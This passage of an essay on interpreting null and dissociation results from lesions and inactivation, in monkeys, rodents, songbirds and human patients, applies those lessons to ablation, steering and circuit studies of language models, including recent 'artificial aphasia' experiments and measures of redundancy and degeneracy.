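Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, tested LIP again in four monkeys. Two judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers first mapped the part of LIP that is active while a monkey prepares an eye movement, then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give the neurons an artificial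 receptor that suppresses their activity in response to the drug clozapine.

In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the affected side less often than before. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they answered correctly on only about 60% of trials when the affected side was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other side was. The bias then shrank and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. The neurons remained silent throughout, so the recovery must have come from elsewhere in the brain.

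By the end of a session, two of the monkeys had recovered in the decision task but still neglected the affected side when the researchers offered them a treat on each side. A researcher who tested only the decision task late in a session would have reported a null result and missed this deficit.

Jeurissen and colleagues argue that their findings explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. Katz and colleagues used smaller injections, which may have left many relevant neurons active, weakening the deficit and speeding up recovery. Their typical session also had about 400 trials, so a session average would have included many trials after most of the bias had faded. But Katz and colleagues had looked for such a change over time and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues also point out that the earlier study mainly used a different motion display, whose conspicuous moving elements might let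 a monkey decide without adding up evidence. Katz and colleagues also tried the classic moving dots and found no deficit, but in only two experiments. These two studies alone don't show which difference mattered most.

The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias against one side but an inconsistent effect on the monkeys' sensitivity to the evidence. Katz and colleagues measured sensitivity quite precisely but bias much less precisely. The same rough calculation as before gives an interval for the bias of about 10% in either direction. LIP could therefore influence which target a monkey chooses without being the place where the brain weighs the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing one LIP is a poor test of this, because the LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options.

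Brain imaging shows where some of the compensation may come from. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reviews two experiments that silenced LIP on one side and scanned the whole brain, and reports that activity rose in connected areas of both hemispheres. In one experiment, the increase occurred when monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against it. This is consistent with compensation, but the increase alone does not show that those areas restored the behavior.

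### The same area after different training

A brain area can be necessary for a task after one kind of training and unnecessary after another. *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training* (Liu and Pack, 2017) reports that silencing MT had little effect on monkeys that had practiced judging the direction of moving stripes. After the monkeys had practiced with moving dots, silencing MT severely impaired their judgments. Liu and Pack suggest that training changes whether motion information comes from MT or from lower-level visual areas.

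Newsome and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that their results did not mean that all, or even most, motion perception depends on MT. They had chosen a stimulus to drive MT neurons strongly and give the monkey as little other information as possible, so the strong effect of their lesions was partly due to the design of the task.

Experiments on hearing show how an animal can avoid depending on a brain area. The review *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes animals that had to tell rising tones from falling ones. Damage to the auditory cortex severely impaired them when both tones covered the same range of frequencies. When the ranges only partly overlapped, the impairment was mild, because the animals could listen for the first or last frequency and ignore the direction. An experimenter who thought both versions measured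 the perception of direction would have underestimated what the auditory cortex does.

An area can also become unnecessary once training is complete. For *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) taught rats to press a lever twice. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the presses had to be 700 milliseconds apart, and the rats practiced for 10,000 to 15,000 trials. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of movements. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, which most scientists assumed was producing the sequence, and the rats could still perform it.

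Olveczky (2015) compared 11 rats that lost their motor cortex before training with 15 intact rats, and found that the lesioned rats could not learn the task. A study that lesioned only trained rats would have missed the motor cortex's role in learning, even if the lesions had destroyed the whole area.

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, studied what replaces the motor cortex. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, receives input from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Silencing the cortical neurons that project to the striatum prevented rats from learning the lever task but had no effect once they had learned it. Silencing the thalamic neurons disrupted the learned movements, and the rats went back to the way rats normally press levers. The original null result therefore holds for performing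 the skill but not for learning it.

### Temporary and permanent loss

Kawai and colleagues tested their rats after permanent damage to the motor cortex and a period of recovery, and the rats could still perform the learned skill. Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a similar task, and the movements deteriorated severely.

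There are two ways to explain such a difference. The area may normally help produce the behavior, with other parts of the brain taking over after permanent damage. The temporary test is then correct, and the null result is misleading. Alternatively, the area may never have helped produce the behavior, but suddenly silencing it disturbs other areas that do. Neurologists call this diaschisis, a loss of function in an intact area because a connected area has stopped working. The null result would then be correct, since the deficit comes from the disturbance to those other areas.

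Otchy and colleagues found evidence for diaschisis in songbirds. Silencing the region Nif badly degraded the birds' learned songs, but after permanent damage to Nif the songs recovered within days. Silencing Nif also disturbed HVC, a song-control region that receives input from Nif. After the lesions, HVC activity returned to normal over the same days as the songs. This suggests that HVC can produce the song without instructions from Nif but depends on a normal level of input until it adapts. The songbird result does not prove that the same thing happens in the rat's motor cortex, where the researchers did not trace the disturbance in the same way.

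Some skills do seem to need the motor cortex while the animal performs them. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), switching off the cortex with light stopped animals from starting or completing a learned reach for a food pellet. The paper suggests that its result differs from Kawai and colleagues' because pressing a lever requires good timing but not an exact reach to a target. This is supported by the one rat in Kawai and colleagues' study that made precise movements to the lever, which got significantly worse after the damage. But the reaching experiment also used sudden silencing, so diaschisis could explain some of its effect.

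Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, tested both temporary silencing and permanent damage of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Their mice used their whiskers to detect an object and pressed a lever to get water. Temporary silencing impaired the mice's performance. Permanent damage also impaired it at first, but the mice had fully recovered by the next session. Mice that lost the barrel cortex before training learned the task normally, unlike the rats without a motor cortex.

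Unlike the songbirds, whose songs came back without retraining, the mice needed experience with the task to recover, and they recovered faster if they returned to it soon after the damage. The mice may have learned to rely on other signals, while the birds seem to have needed only time for HVC to settle. In both cases, testing a few days later would have produced a null result.

Slonina and colleagues discuss a distinction some researchers draw between instructive and permissive roles for a brain area. An area with an instructive role supplies the information that guides the behavior, while one with a permissive role only keeps other areas in a working state. Slonina and colleagues doubt the view that recovery from permanent damage is a reliable sign of a permissive role, because other circuits could also take over from an instructive area. An animal may even learn a different way to solve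 the task, especially if the experimenter keeps rewarding correct answers during the silencing.

Studies of people with brain damage have the same difficulty and less control. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) gives reasons why a real link between damage and symptoms may not show up in a group of patients. Some patients may have recovered by the time of testing. Patients may also have used different brain regions for the same ability before the injury, so damage to one region affects only some of them. Parts of the brain that look intact on a scan may not be working properly because they have lost input from the damaged part.

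Seghier and Price quote Grobstein's observation that if an animal still performs a task after losing a brain area, the rest of the brain must be sufficient for the task. The null result therefore establishes something about the remaining brain, but it doesn't show whether the missing area contributed before it was lost.

### Help from the other hemisphere

Compensation can also happen within a fraction of a second. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) trained mice to wait briefly before licking to the left or right. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres encoded the planned movement. They used light to silence one side for part of this time. After the silencing ended, the activity that predicted the coming movement quickly returned to the course it would have taken without the interruption.

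Activity recovered after the researchers silenced one hemisphere but not after they silenced both, which suggests that one hemisphere normally corrects the other. Yet each hemisphere could maintain the plan alone after the researchers cut the connection between them. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of redundancy than one-sided silencing alone could provide.

Slonina and colleagues report a similar result for locating sounds. Cooling the primary auditory cortex and a neighboring area called the dorsal zone together caused a deficit as large as the one researchers had often attributed to the primary auditory cortex. Cooling either area alone caused a smaller deficit. The joint test changed the interpretation of an earlier positive result, since researchers had probably affected both areas while attributing the deficit to only one.

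Katz and colleagues placed both targets on one side to try to exclude this kind of help without silencing the other hemisphere. This reduced the other LIP's advantage, but that area may still have contributed. Silencing LIP on both sides would have been a more direct test.

### Silent sites in the human brain

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Stimulating the brain through these electrodes can produce a movement, a flash of light, an emotion or a memory, but often the patient notices nothing. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation of the human brain*, Fox and colleagues (2020) collected reports from 67 people after stimulation at 1,537 sites in the cortex.

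How often stimulation had an effect depended strongly on the site's network. Effects were frequent and simple in networks that handle a single sense or control movement, but rarer, more varied and more complex in networks that combine many kinds of information. A site where stimulation has no effect is therefore unusual in the motor cortex but ordinary in much of the frontal lobe.

In *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) use such results to argue against two families of theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theories, we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems. According to higher-order theories, we are conscious of a perception when the brain also represents us as having it. Many supporters of each give the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central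 role.

Raccah, Block and Fox reviewed decades of brain stimulation in people. Stimulating the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex reliably changed experience, often by producing emotions. But stimulating the anterolateral prefrontal cortex, the region that matters most to prefrontal theories of consciousness, rarely produced anything that patients could report. When stimulation anywhere in the prefrontal cortex did have an effect, the effect was not clearly related to what the patient was seeing or hearing at the time. They argue that if the prefrontal cortex were essential for conscious perception, disturbing it should change how patients perceive their surroundings. They suggest that prefrontal activity that correlates with perception may reflect later thinking about what the person has perceived.

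A positive control for the method in general strengthens the argument. The same method produces clear effects in sensory and motor areas, so the equipment works and the currents are strong enough to influence some parts of the cortex.

Supporters of prefrontal theories had already contested an earlier version of the case. In *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* (2017), Odegaard, Knight and Lau argued that prefrontal damage affects subjective perception and that prefrontal activity reflects what a person perceives. They attributed the opposite impression to studies with insensitive methods. They also distinguished performing a visual task from the experience of seeing. A patient could do well at the task even though the experience had changed, and a test of performance would then give a null result despite the change.

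Stimulation may also fail because of how neurons are arranged in an area. Newsome and colleagues said that their stimulation was possible only because neighboring MT neurons prefer the same direction. A current that activates all of them adds to one consistent signal. In much of the prefrontal cortex, neighboring neurons respond to different things, and many respond to combinations of things, so activating them together may produce a pattern that does not represent anything in particular. A positive control in the motor cortex cannot show that stimulation would work in an area organized this way.

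Raccah, Block and Fox could answer that a meaningless pattern should still interfere with perception if the area is essential for it. That is a fair objection to any theory that needs every small part of the prefrontal cortex. It is weaker if the information is spread over a large area or both hemispheres, because the undisturbed parts could then compensate for a small disturbance, as they did in the mice that planned their licks.

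Whether an effect is detected also depends on how it is measured. Salzman and colleagues detected their effects by comparing a monkey's choices over many trials with weak motion. A patient asked only whether anything felt different would probably not notice a change equivalent to another 7.7% of the dots moving left. Even in MT, stimulation had no significant effect at half of the sites. The silent prefrontal sites are good evidence that stimulating a site there does not generally produce a vivid change in perception, but much weaker evidence that the prefrontal cortex has no role in perception.

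### From brains to frozen transformers

A language model under study is normally frozen, meaning its weights, the numbers it learned in training, no longer change. This removes several of the problems above. The model cannot relearn a task after an ablation, so the effect won't fade over several hundred prompts as the monkeys' bias did. If each prompt runs separately, earlier prompts don't affect later results. There is also no recovery period in which other parts could take over.

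In a model, an experimenter can also control the dose exactly, by setting a direction's coordinate to a chosen value at every token and checking that it has that value. Katz and colleagues had to estimate how far the muscimol spread, and Fetsch and colleagues reduced activity by an amount that varied from trial to trial. But exact control doesn't show that the dose was large enough to matter, or that the direction was the one the model uses.

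Later layers still respond to the change within the same run, and they may restore the missing information from another source, just as one hemisphere of the mouse's brain corrected the other within a single trial. This requires no learning, because the model's existing weights do it.

Text generation gives a model another way to recover, because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Suppose a model has begun to refuse a request, and a researcher then ablates the feature that triggered the refusal. The words "I can't help" are still in the input, and may be enough to continue the refusal. Ablating the feature from the start, before the model has written any of the refusal, would be a different test.

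Diaschisis has a counterpart in models. Later layers learned to work with activations in their normal range, and zero ablation may push those activations outside it. The behavior can then fail even if the feature never carried information that the behavior needs. A frozen model can't adapt as the songbirds' HVC did within days, so every ablation in it is closer to temporary silencing than to a permanent lesion with time to recover.

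Mean ablation reduces this risk because, roughly speaking, it keeps a feature's permissive contribution and removes its instructive one. Neuroscientists can't easily do the same, because muscimol stops a neuron's background firing along with its signal. Mean ablation still carries some risk, because the average can be an abnormal value.

Ablating a component of a trained model also can't show whether the component was needed to learn a behavior. It might have been essential during learning and unnecessary afterwards, as motor cortex was for Kawai and colleagues' rats. The null result would then be correct only for the finished model. To test the component's role in learning, researchers would have to train a model without it. Further training can also change which components a model relies on, just as practice with dots changed how much the monkeys relied on MT. A null result from one version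 of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if both behave in the same way.

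## Double dissociation

Neuroscientists often try to learn more from a null effect by pairing it with a positive one. If damage to part of the brain impairs one task and spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued for a stronger pattern, which he called a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs task X and spares task Y, while damage to area B impairs Y and spares X.

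Two patients with memory problems became a classic example of double dissociation. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. KF, who had an injury to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits but had normal long-term learning.

Davies's *Double Dissociation* explains that KF mattered so much because the case contradicted the prevailing model of memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted that model, because damage to the later stage would leave the earlier one intact. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he told his colleague Elizabeth Warrington that the case was theoretically impossible.

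### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from these two patients to separate mechanisms depends on four premises:

1. Before their injuries, both patients had the same mental architecture.
2. Damage removes or weakens parts of that architecture but does not add new ones.
3. If damage impairs a task, it has reached something that the task uses.
4. If damage spares a task, it has reached nothing that the task uses.

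It follows from the last two premises that HM's surgery removed something used in forming lasting memories but not in repeating digits, and that KF's injury damaged something used in repeating digits but not in forming lasting memories. So each task uses at least one part that the other does not, although the two may share many others.

A language model meets the first premise because researchers can make both lesions in copies of the same network. It largely meets the second because a frozen model cannot learn a new way to do the task. The third can fail if an ablation pushes later layers outside their normal range. The fourth lets researchers infer from a null effect that a component plays no part in a task, and a double dissociation requires this inference twice.

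A small circuit shows how the fourth premise can fail. Suppose that two tasks depend on three components, all of them on:

X = A and (B or C)

Y = B and (A or C)

Removing A stops X but not Y, because B and C are still on. Removing B stops Y but not X. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both tasks use all three components. If C had been off, removing either A or B would have stopped both tasks. The experiment correctly shows that, while C is on, X needs A and Y does not, but concluding that Y never uses A would be a mistake.

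The null results can also depend on when and how researchers test. For example, a double dissociation that relied on Katz and colleagues' null result for LIP would have been in doubt once Jeurissen and colleagues found a temporary bias.

Cut-offs can also make a small difference between scores look like a dissociation. If researchers call a score normal when it is within two standard deviations of the average for healthy people, a patient could be just inside that limit on one task and just outside it on another. Davies reports that John Crawford and colleagues therefore require a significant difference between the patient's two scores. The same rule is useful for ablations, since a significant drop on one benchmark and a nonsignificant drop on another may be nearly the same size.

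### Two tasks, one resource

A single dissociation can arise because one task is harder. Suppose one mechanism supports both task X and task Y, and an injury destroys part of it. Performance on X stays at 100% until half the mechanism is gone, then falls linearly, reaching zero when three quarters is gone. Performance on Y falls by one percentage point for each percent of damage.

| Share of the mechanism destroyed | Task X | Task Y |
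|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |

A patient with 40% damage performs normally on X and poorly on Y, although both tasks use the same mechanism. A patient with 80% damage does better on Y than on X. Someone who compared each patient's two scores would think they had found a double dissociation. Shallice described this problem in 1988 and called such patterns resource artefacts.

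The patient with 80% damage does worse than the other patient on both tasks, which reveals the artefact. Researchers should therefore compare the patients on each task and count the result as a double dissociation only if one patient does better on X and the other does better on Y. A single mechanism cannot produce that result if more damage never improves performance, because the patient with less damage will do at least as well on both tasks.

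Suppose an ablation lowers a model's arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 60% and leaves its spelling accuracy at 98%. Arithmetic may just be easier to disrupt than spelling. To rule this out, researchers would need a second ablation that harms spelling more, and arithmetic less, than the first did.

Passing this test does not prove that each task has its own part. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two modules but in different proportions. Suppose X needs at least 80% of module M and 30% of module N, while Y needs 30% of M and 80% of N. Destroying half of M stops X and spares Y, and destroying half of N does the reverse. The double dissociation appears only at intermediate levels of damage, because destroying either module completely would stop both tasks.

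A double dissociation may occur even when there are no distinct modules. In Shallice's example of two patients, one sees well at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and the reverse is true of the other. Their injuries affected different places on one continuous map of the visual field.

### Dissociations in artificial networks

Psychologists could test the inference directly once they had artificial networks to damage. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that received a written word and produced its meaning as a set of semantic features. Feed-forward connections carried information from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections then helped the network settle on a complete meaning. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words.

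The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. A researcher who saw only the impairments might have concluded that the network stored the two kinds of word separately.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. The network had two parts that did different things, and the double dissociation was a sign of this. It would have been a mistake to name the parts after the words they affected. But random damage to either set of connections could also produce either impairment, so two patients with opposite problems might have had damage to the same part.

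Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that networks without modules produced only single dissociations, provided they were large enough. In very small networks, a single neuron can act as a module. Bullinaria later found that damage throughout a network without modules could produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity each make a word easier to learn and harder to lose, so researchers who vary both at once can mistake their combined effect for evidence of two mechanisms.

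Juola and Plunkett (1998) raised a statistical objection in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with one route and one mechanism, and argued that these were just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose researchers make 1,000 random lesions and subtract each damaged network's score on Y from its score on X. If the differences follow a normal distribution around zero, about 23 will be more than two standard deviations above zero and about 23 more than two below. Choosing one lesion from each tail gives a double dissociation by chance. Researchers who search thousands of attention heads for selective effects run the same risk unless they confirm the effects on new data.

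The inference can fail in the other direction too. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's real modules. Chater concludes that researchers cannot rely on the pattern as a general method for discovering cognitive structure and must judge each case with other evidence. Bullinaria writes that Dunn and Kirsner had already shown in 1988 that inferring modularity from double dissociation is not justified in general. They returned to the subject in a 2003 editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* The crossed pattern does exclude the simple model above, in which both tasks depend on one resource and damage never improves performance.

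Davies accepts the critics' point that other explanations are always possible, but thinks researchers never needed a double dissociation to prove that mechanisms are separate. No scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it. A double dissociation supports separate mechanisms if they explain it better than the alternatives. In the same way, KF's case supported a route to long-term memory that bypasses short-term memory.

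On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the pattern would be without separate mechanisms. If the pattern is ten times as likely with separate mechanisms as without them, a researcher who began with even odds should end with ten to one in favor of separate mechanisms. But if the researcher found the pattern by searching 1,000 lesions, a single mechanism would probably have produced such a pattern too, so the odds should change much less.

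### A grid of circuits and tasks

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's mechanism for a task as a circuit, a small set of components and connections sufficient to perform it. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating such claims, says that most studies ablate a circuit and measure only the task it is supposed to perform. A drop in performance then shows that the circuit is necessary for that task, but it might be necessary for every other task too, just as a factory's power line is necessary for every product the factory makes.

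The guide recommends a grid with one row for each circuit and one column for each task. Researchers ablate each circuit in turn and record how much performance drops on every task. If each circuit is specific to its own task, the large effects lie on the diagonal and the other cells are close to zero. With two circuits and two tasks, this pattern is an ordinary double dissociation.

A row with large effects throughout suggests that the circuit provides a resource many tasks need. A column with large effects throughout suggests that the task depends on many parts of the model, although the task may just be difficult. Because tasks differ in difficulty, researchers should compare circuits within a column before comparing tasks within a row. A row of zeros is harder to interpret, because the circuit could be irrelevant or redundant, or the ablation could have failed.

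A larger grid also requires more null effects, from two for two circuits to 90 for ten. Each null effect supports the claim of specificity only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

### Language and thought in language models

Some areas of the human brain respond strongly to language but barely to arithmetic or music, and people with damage limited to these areas can often still calculate and reason. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that test what people use language for, such as recalling a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

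For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with those from an altered input. For "The keys on the cabinet", the altered input was "The key on the cabinet", which takes a singular verb instead of a plural one. They then compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of performance on one task that another task's circuit preserves.

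| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuits for two formal tasks overlap only slightly more than other pairs do, so overlap gives little evidence of a division between formal and functional tasks. The measure can give higher values, as it did for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.43. Cross-task faithfulness gives better evidence, and clustering the tasks by it separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones. Even so, a typical formal circuit preserved only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so the models do not seem to have one general circuit for grammar.

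These results form a different grid from the one *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends, because Hanna and colleagues kept a circuit and disrupted everything else, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A low value means that a circuit cannot perform another task alone, but it does not show that the model could still perform that task without the circuit. Low overlap is also weaker evidence of separate functions than it may seem, because a model with two interchangeable copies of a mechanism could have two circuits for the same task with no overlap.

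AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words to find the units that responded most selectively to the sentences. They then zeroed those units in ten models and tested the models' language abilities. Zeroing the most selective 0.125% of all units caused a large drop (0.8 standard deviations), while zeroing as many random units caused a very small one (0.1). With the most selective 1% zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", whereas with a random 1% zeroed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog."

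This shows that the selected units matter much more than random ones, but not that they matter only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them cannot understand its input, so it cannot perform any task presented in words. In the grid, language units would have a row of large effects, as a power line would. The researchers also looked for units specific to demanding reasoning and units specific to understanding other people's beliefs. Ablating the reasoning units had the expected selective effect in only three of the ten models, and ablating the belief units did so in only four.

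Hanna and colleagues suspect that the method may have found outlier neurons, whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of their neighbors. Zeroing such neurons could disrupt a model whatever they normally do. But AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t statistic, which divides the difference between a unit's responses to sentences and to made-up words by how much those responses vary. Large activations alone don't increase it. Zeroing random units with equally large activations would be a fairer control and could settle whether outliers explain the disruption.

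### Artificial aphasias

Brain damage can also cause aphasia, a language disorder with several types. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and often leave out grammatical words, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Three studies from 2026 tested whether damage to language models produces similarly distinct problems.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary transformer, OLMo, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 64 small subnetworks in every layer. The researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which units contributed most to the training. They then damaged up to 2% of those units in the original models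 and gave the models a text version of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100.

Damaging the selected units lowered the scores more than damaging random ones. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar final scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster, which the researchers see as evidence that the model's functions are more separate. But the comparison uses one overall score, so it cannot show a double dissociation. The Wernicke lesion might just have been more severe. Scoring grammar and meaning separately for each lesion would be a better test.

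Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, measured separate symptoms. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero, in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model checked the 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Attention damage caused at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses, and MLP damage did so in 59.4%. MLP damage more often made answers vague or off-topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms.

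The difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone does not explain it. But the difference is one of degree, because neither kind of damage spared any broad ability. The models' symptoms also differed greatly from those of patients. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of samples from patients, and their meaning was unclear in 14.4%, compared with 45.2% for patients.

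In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, the difference between attention and MLPs returned. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one part of the MLPs caused repetition in 41% of outputs, while similar damage to one part of the attention mechanism caused it in only 2%. Researchers who had damaged only single layers of this model would have found no effect in any of them, and could have mistaken that for evidence that none of the layers mattered.

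*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) combines lesions with steering in 11 models. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize types of aphasia from patients' retellings of Cinderella and instructions for making a sandwich. To find a lesion, they ranked attention heads by how much ablating each one made an answer look like the target type. They ablated more and more heads together until the classifier gave that type a probability above one half, then restored any unneeded heads.

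The search succeeded in 15 of 22 attempts for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. Yet the two lesions for the same model and task typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller one, about three times as many as expected by chance. On new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. This is what one would expect from Juola and Plunkett's objection. The search had found sets of heads whose removal happened to give the right kind of answer to one prompt.

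To get a steering direction, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations on transcripts from healthy people from its average activations on transcripts from patients with one type of aphasia. They added this direction to intact models, using one prompt to choose the layer and strength and six others for testing. Two experts judged the answers, and the table counts an answer if at least one expert gave it the label.

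| Steering direction | Labeled Broca's | Labeled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's | 44 of 76 (58%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Wernicke's | 13 of 77 (17%) | 44 of 77 (57%) |

The large values lie on the diagonal, and each direction has a larger effect than the other in its own column, so a difference in strength alone cannot explain the results. This is the crossed pattern of a double dissociation, produced by adding features instead of removing components. Unlike the effects of the lesions, the pattern also held on new prompts.

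Even this does not show that the two directions are separate mechanisms. Their median cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task, where 1 means identical directions. Most of each direction represents what the two types of aphasia have in common, and a small part distinguishes them. Two interventions can therefore have clearly different effects even when they change the activations in mostly the same way.

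The researchers also tried to reverse the lesions by removing the matching aphasia direction from the damaged models. In 53 of 54 cases, the classifier no longer detected the target type. But 52 of those 53 answers were gibberish, and removing a random direction had the same effect on the classifier's result in 50 or 51 cases. Without the comparison to random directions, the result could have looked like strong evidence that the lesions caused aphasia by activating the matching feature.

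## Redundancy and degeneracy

A behavior may survive the loss of a component because the system contains a copy of that component, or because a different component gives the same result in this case. Unlike a copy, which can replace the original everywhere, a different component may do so only in some situations.

Redundancy in the strict sense is duplication by interchangeable parts. Degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described throughout biology in 2001, means that structurally different parts can produce the same output in some contexts and do different things in others. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Someone who injures one hand can still lift the cup with the other. But most people write well with only one hand, so the same injury may greatly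 impair their writing.

Surgeons used to think that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the brain's hemispheres, had no effect on behavior. Paclet and Duprat (2026) write in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that tests of one hemisphere at a time later revealed deficits. They argue that observing a system in a single context cannot distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, because both give the same result until conditions change.

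Some researchers use these words differently. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (2022) lists "functional redundancy" and "distributed redundancy" as other names for degeneracy. For Sajid and colleagues, redundancy means inefficiency, such as lifting a cup with both hands when one would do.

### Measuring overlap

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure of redundancy and a measure of degeneracy. Both use mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable tells you about another, in bits. A variable that tells you the result of a fair coin toss with certainty carries one bit about it. To capture causes and not just correlations, the experimenter sets a group of units at random and calculates the mutual information between their settings and the output.

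Let I(S) be the result for a group S, and let X be the whole system of n units. Paclet and Duprat give the measures in this form:

R = (sum of I for every single unit) − I(X)

D = sum over k from 1 to n of [average I for groups of k units − (k/n) × I(X)]

Redundancy (R) is positive if the units' separate contributions add up to more than the contribution of the whole system. Degeneracy (D) is positive if small groups of units contribute more than their proportional share.

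In the circuit Y = A or B, both units are initially off. If the experimenter sets A by a coin toss and leaves B off, Y always matches A, so I(A) is 1 bit. I(B) is 1 bit for the same reason. If separate coin tosses set both units, Y is on in three cases out of four, and I(A, B) is 0.81 bits.

R = 1 + 1 − 0.81 = 1.19

D = (1 − 0.81/2) + (0.81 − 0.81) = 0.59

If each unit controlled a separate output, the three values would be 1, 1 and 2 bits, and both R and D would be zero.

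The result changes if both units start on. Setting A at random then has no effect on Y, because B keeps Y on. I(A) and I(B) are both zero and I(A, B) is still 0.81, so R is −0.81. A negative value, called synergy, means that the units give more information about Y together than separately. Ablations usually test this second state.

With two units, D is always half of R, so comparing the two measures cannot distinguish copies from degenerate parts. With three units, a difference can appear. In the first circuit below, one output is on if A, B or C is on. The second circuit has three outputs. One is on if A or B is on, another if B or C is on, and the third if A or C is on. All units are initially off.

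| | Three copies, one output | Three units, three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information from one unit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Information from two units | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Information from all three | 0.54 | 2.00 |
| R for the whole circuit | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| R within a pair | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| D | 1.27 | 1.00 |

The copies overlap even in pairs. In the second circuit, the overlap appears only when all three units are included, which is the pattern Paclet and Duprat associate with degeneracy. But D is higher for the copies, so comparing groups of different sizes is better than relying on D alone.

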